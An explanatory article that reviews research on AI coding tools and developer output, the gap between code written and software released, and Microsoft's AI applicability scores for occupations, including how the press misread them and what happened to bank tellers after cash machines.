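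Developers probably use AI most in weeks when they are coding a lot anyway. To reduce this bias, *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, 2026) compared each of 16,223 Microsoft engineers with themselves in different weeks and adjusted for the time they spent coding. Engineers completed 40.5% more pull requests in their heaviest weeks of Copilot use than in weeks without it. The adjustment helps, but engineers may also have had easier tasks in the heavy weeks. Microsoft employees wrote both studies, and Microsoft sells these tools, as Murphy-Hill and colleagues acknowledge.

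Pull requests may also be a worse measure of output now that agents can produce them easily. In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told engineers to use AI to double the number they merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows 802 of the company's developers and finds strong evidence that AI raised the number, though again without randomisation. The load on each reviewer doubled, and within months automated review covered more of the code than human review did. A target like this gives developers a reason to split their work into smaller pieces, and a colleague or an automated tool has to check every extra pull request.

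### More code than releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked the gains from writing code through to the finished product. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and three kinds of tool: autocomplete, interactive agents that work under a developer's supervision, and autonomous agents that take a task and return a pull request. They matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from a year earlier, because an apparent non-user from the same year might have been using AI privately. The table shows their estimates for 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

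| Stage | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not estimated |

The gains from the three kinds of tool add up to about 180% for commits. For releases, the packaged versions that developers publish for others to use, the total is only 30%, which leaves out autonomous agents because they cannot publish a release themselves.

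These are averages of each person's percentage change, so someone who goes from one commit a week to two counts as a 100% gain. Interactive agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active quarter, who are probably closer to full-time professionals. Some of the gain may reflect people adopting tools when they are about to be busy. Developers who adopted Docker, a packaging tool without AI, made 23% more commits, which Demirer and colleagues treat as an upper limit on this bias. Their autocomplete results only loosely match those of the earlier company trials, though they describe the two as consistent. Commits rose by 36% in their study and 14% in the trials, while pull requests rose by 11% and 26%, respectively.

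They argue that the gains shrink because people are the bottleneck. Someone has to review the extra code, fit it into the project and decide when the result is ready. In their model, each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. If the previous stage's output grows by a factor *A* and people put in no more effort, the next stage's output grows by a factor of (0.75 × *A*⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3). The researchers chose the numbers in this formula to fit the autocomplete results. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28, for which the formula gives a 54% gain in files. Applying the formula again at each later stage gives gains of 30% for commits, 19% for pull requests, 13% for projects and 9% for releases, which are fairly close to the first column of the table.

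By the same formula, a tool that only speeds up coding could raise output by at most 59% in files and 9% in releases, even if it produced unlimited code with no effort from the developer. Interactive agents did better than this, which suggests that they also help at later stages. The limit is probably higher than the formula gives, because it leaves out the extra time developers have for review when they type less. Counting releases may also understate the gain if each release now contains more.

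### Augmenting a stage or partly automating it

Demirer and colleagues ask whether AI tools augment or automate each stage of the work, and call automation partial when a person still has to review the output. Autocomplete augments writing code and does nothing at the other stages. Interactive agents partly automate writing code and editing files, and augment making commits and pull requests. Autonomous agents partly or fully automate all four stages. People still put the project together and release it.

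When work is only partly automated, useful output is the smaller of what the AI produces and what people have time to review. If an agent opens fifty pull requests in a week and the team can review twenty, the other thirty wait. A faster agent would only lengthen the queue, but code that was easier to check would shorten it.

Demirer and colleagues call the distinction between augmentation and partial automation "largely semantic" as far as output goes, because either can increase it by the same amount. A rise in pull requests therefore isn't enough to tell whether a tool is helping developers with their work or doing it for them.

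They also looked for signs that people want more software, which the ten developers' jobs depend on. The number of new iPhone and iPad apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But the total number of ratings that new apps received in their first three months did not increase, and the share with fewer than ten ratings grew from about 79% to 86%. The extra apps may be worse, or people may not have the time and attention for them. These figures are weak evidence about the software that companies write for their own use or sell to other businesses, where demand could be growing much faster.

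In Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*, Demirer advises employers to make teams smaller and put more resources into the later stages of development, such as merging, releasing and maintaining software. Employers could retrain some developers or hire new people for that work, or keep all their developers and have more teams working on more projects. Smaller teams would not reduce the total number of jobs if employers created enough new ones.

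## What does Microsoft's study of occupations measure?

Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Working with AI*, measured how much the activities that make up each occupation overlap with what people successfully use a chatbot for. All five authors worked at Microsoft. They used about 200,000 US conversations with Bing Copilot, the company's free chatbot, from January to September 2024. Interpreters, historians and writers ranked at or near the top, and some news sites presented the ranking as a list of jobs that AI would eliminate. The researchers had no data on employment and did not know what the people chatting did for a living, so the study can't show whether AI will eliminate these jobs.

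### Two activities in one conversation

O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, lists 18,796 tasks and groups them into more general work activities. Tomlinson and colleagues used a level of grouping with 332 activities, such as responding to customer inquiries. Many occupations share activities. For example, economists, credit analysts and marketing managers all "analyze market or industry conditions". Sharing activities across occupations suited the data, because nobody could tell whether a question about code came from a web developer, a data scientist or someone who doesn't code for work. The study counts a conversation about programming towards every occupation that involves programming.

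A language model, GPT-4o, matched each conversation to work activities twice, once for what the user wanted to do and once for what the AI did. If someone asks how to print a document and Copilot explains, the user's goal is to operate office equipment, and the AI's action is to train someone to use equipment. In 40% of conversations, the two sets of activities did not overlap.

The user in this example still prints the document herself, so AI has augmented her task. AI has also automated a task for someone at the help desk if she would otherwise have asked there, but not if she would have worked it out alone. The transcript doesn't show which she would have done. Computer user support specialists, who give this kind of help, have one of the 40 highest scores in the study.

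Across the whole sample, people mostly wanted to gather information, write, and communicate with others, while the AI mostly explained, advised, and taught. Training others in work procedures was about 18 times as common among the AI's actions as among users' goals. Buying goods or services was 118 times as common among users' goals as among the AI's actions.

### How the score works

The AI applicability score combines four numbers for each activity in an occupation. The first is the activity's share of Copilot use, which must be at least 0.05%, or roughly 100 to 300 conversations in the main sample of 100,000. The second, completion rate, is the share of conversations in which a smaller model rated the user's task as completed. The third, scope, is the share of conversations in which Copilot showed it could handle at least a moderate part of the work the activity covers. Editing a whole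 report would count, but explaining what a mitochondrion is would not, since that is a tiny part of biological research. The fourth is the activity's weight in the occupation, which comes from surveys of workers about how relevant and important their tasks are.

For each activity above the 0.05% threshold, the researchers multiply weight by completion rate by scope, and then add up the results:

score = Σ (weight × completion rate × scope)

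They do this once for users' goals and once for the AI's actions, then average the two scores. The table shows how one of these scores is calculated for an invented occupation with three activities.

| Activity | Weight | Completion rate × scope | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing reports | 0.5 | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 | 0.200 |
| Answering clients' questions | 0.3 | 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 | 0.108 |
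| Inspecting equipment | 0.2 | Below the threshold | 0 |
| Score | | | 0.308 |

Tomlinson and colleagues recommend using the score only to compare occupations with each other, because the order of the occupations changes little with the threshold. The threshold itself is partly arbitrary. If they required an activity to make up 1% of Copilot use, almost no American workers would have half of their work covered, but at 0.01%, almost all of them would. Above the threshold, an activity that accounts for a fifth of all use counts the same as one that barely qualifies. A score of 0.308 therefore doesn't mean that AI can do 31% of the job or save 31% of the worker's time.

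The ranking mostly reflects whether people use Copilot for an occupation's activities at all. Ranking occupations by this alone gives nearly the same order as the full score, with a rank correlation of 0.88 (1 would be identical). Copilot's success at those activities matters a great deal for a few occupations, though. Graphic designers and animators would be in the top 3% based on use alone, but they end up near the middle because Copilot was bad at visual design in 2024. Image tools have improved since, so this is probably one of the most outdated parts of the ranking.

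### From interpreters to pile drivers

The paper has changed since July 2025, when its subtitle was *Measuring the Occupational Implications of Generative AI*. The revised subtitle refers to the "applicability" of AI, which is closer to what the researchers measured. They also fixed a problem with broad activities such as "provide general assistance to others", which can mean answering a question or lifting a suitcase. When a chatbot answered questions, it was also getting credit for the physical tasks in the same category. Physical tasks no longer count towards the half of the score that covers what the AI did.

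As a result, passenger attendants fell from third place to twelfth, and restaurant hosts and hostesses dropped out of the top 40. Interpreters and translators are still first, with a score of 0.49. Among the broad occupational groups, sales was first in July 2025 with 0.32, ahead of computer and mathematical jobs with 0.30. Both now score 0.29, and office and administrative support is next with 0.26. Healthcare support is lowest with 0.05, just below farming and construction. Pile driver operators and roofers score close to zero.

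The scores broadly agree with earlier predictions by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who had people judge which tasks a language model could help someone finish in half the time. The correlation is 0.73, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Some of this agreement is unsurprising, since both studies use O*NET's description of each job. When larger occupations are given more weight, the scores' correlation with wages is only 0.13, partly because the high scorers include many poorly paid sales and office workers as well as programmers. Counting all occupations equally gives a stronger correlation, which Tomlinson and colleagues think may explain why earlier studies found that AI mainly affects better-paid work.

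The study's labels are noisy. Three of its authors matched 100 test conversations to activities by hand, and their agreement with the model averaged about 0.40 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed with each other only a little more, at about 0.51, so much of the disagreement arises because the activities themselves are vague. Judgments of scope were less reliable. On a six-point scale, the model and the human raters differed by more than a point on average, compared with nearly two points for random guesses.

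Random errors tend to cancel out over 100,000 conversations, but consistent ones do not. If the model tends to label ordinary advice as "coaching", every occupation that involves coaching will score too high. Noise in the scope ratings also weakens the finding that best fits the idea of a copilot, that the AI could help with a broader part of people's work than it could perform itself.

### Forty jobs "at risk"

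In July 2025 the technology site Windows Central ran the headline "AI threatens to eliminate 40 job roles", attributed the finding to Microsoft and declared it "RIP for journalists". The number 40 is the length of a table in the paper, which ranks several hundred occupations. The table would list the top 40 regardless of how many occupations AI threatened.

By weight, 98% of interpreters' work consists of activities that people often use Copilot for. This doesn't mean that interpreters are 98% replaceable, though the figure is easy to misread that way. A tourist who asks Copilot to translate a menu adds to the figure, and translating a menu is very different from interpreting a murder trial. The figure also covers only the activities in O*NET's list, so it leaves out much of the judgment and knowledge of context that the work takes.

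In August 2025, Microsoft's researchers published a clarification, *Applicability vs. job displacement*, which states that the study "does not draw any conclusions about jobs being eliminated" and that the paper had warned against reading it that way. Gizmodo remarked that Microsoft would naturally want to play down how disruptive its technology could be. That's a fair point about motive, but the clarification is right about the data. In a statement that Gizmodo printed, the lead author, Kiran Tomlinson, said that the score highlights where AI might change work, "not take away or replace jobs". That goes a little too far the other way, because the score can't distinguish between these outcomes.

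Economists have made the same mistake as the press. Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026), in *Rethinking Automation Risk*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, take the scores to show that writing, sales and customer service jobs are "highly susceptible to automation". Their own results should discourage this reading, because high-scoring occupations gained jobs overall between 2019 and 2024 and their wages rose. But this isn't good evidence that AI is harmless, because ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022, more than halfway through the period, and nobody knows how fast these occupations would have grown without AI.

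The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) has used the scores more cautiously. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, from August 2026, combines them with four other measures, one based on the use of Anthropic's Claude and three on judgments of what AI could do. BLS ranked occupations on each measure and used those rankings to sort 831 occupations into four categories of exposure. The highest category contains 206 occupations, including web developers and customer service representatives, according to TechInformed. BLS warns that the categories do not forecast employment, estimate how many workers AI will replace, or distinguish automation from augmentation.

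### What happened to the bank tellers

Tomlinson and colleagues argue that people can hand a task to AI without anyone losing a job, because employers choose whether to cut staff or take on more work. They use the example of bank tellers, citing the economist James Bessen's article *Toil and Technology* (2015). Cash machines automated one of the teller's main tasks, yet between 1985 and 2002, as the number of cash machines in the United States grew from 60,000 to 352,000, the number of tellers rose from 500,000 to 527,000, according to Bessen's figures as given by Econlife (2015). Each branch needed fewer tellers, which made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. Tellers also spent more of their time selling financial products. The economist Timothy Taylor, discussing the same data on his blog, Conversable Economist (2015), adds that banks also opened more branches because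 deregulation made it easier.

The example looks much worse if you follow it past 2002. The BLS counted 520,500 tellers in 2014 and expected about 480,000 in 2024, according to the credit-union news site CUInsight. BLS's *Tellers* puts the number at 339,200 in 2025, down about 35% in eleven years, and projects a further 13% fall by 2035. Job advertisements have fallen faster than jobs, by almost two-thirds since 2010, according to Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller*.

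The example still shows that automating a task can leave an occupation intact for decades. But it also shows that this can end, and that official forecasters may not foresee how quickly. The cash machine made it cheaper to serve customers at a branch, and banks responded by opening more branches. Online banking and mobile deposits then gave customers less reason to visit one. The BLS also expects newer machines to take over more of tellers' remaining tasks, such as issuing debit cards, so some of the remaining decline would come from the kind of automation that the occupation survived earlier.

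AI could increase or reduce the demand for translators. If it makes a translator twice as fast, companies may pay to have far more documents translated. If their staff paste the documents into a chatbot instead, AI will reduce the need for translators, as the banking app did for tellers. The Copilot data may include a lot of this second kind of use, since they come entirely from people who went straight to a chatbot.

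### Copilot at the office in 2026

Bing Copilot was a consumer product, and the researchers could not reliably separate work from homework or leisure. Counts, Chen and colleagues (2026) avoided most of this problem in *AI in the Enterprise* by studying Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, the version that companies buy for their staff. They estimate that 82% to 89% of its use is for work. Their team, also from Microsoft, included all five researchers from the earlier study and applied nearly the same method to 105,000 conversations from one week in February 2026.

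Editing was by far the most common activity, accounting for 22% of users' goals and 16% of what Copilot did. Over the summer of 2025, requests for information fell from 38% to 33% of use while requests to refine text rose from under 22% to 28.5%, so people were using Copilot less like a search engine. Large parts of office work hardly appeared in the conversations. The missing activities make up an estimated 47% of the work in consulting and 37% in banking, including negotiating contracts.

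The applicability scores are much higher than before, at 0.64 for computer and mathematical jobs. This increase doesn't show that AI became twice as applicable in two years, because the users are different, a different model did the labelling, and Counts and colleagues describe the cut-off for scope as "significant" in one place and "moderate" in another.

Microsoft's researchers also conclude that use of Copilot "generally is assistive". People bring it tasks and questions, and its most typical activities are advising, helping with paperwork and providing information. This fits Microsoft's view of AI well, but AI in a chat window can do little except reply, so its use will look assistive whatever happens to the work afterwards.

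Editing is also less clearly assistive than it sounds. The label "edit written materials or documents" might apply both to someone who wants a better ending for her email and to someone who pastes in rough notes and sends whatever comes back. The researchers could not observe what users did after the chat, so they could not tell how much of the writing AI had automated.

The data also leave out what Copilot does directly inside a document or inbox, and the work of agents such as Cowork. Counts and colleagues noticed that programming's share of the chats fell during the summer of 2025, and suggest that programmers may have moved to GitHub Copilot and other tools built into their editors. If they are right, people were still using AI for programming, but in other tools, including coding agents that do much more of the work themselves.
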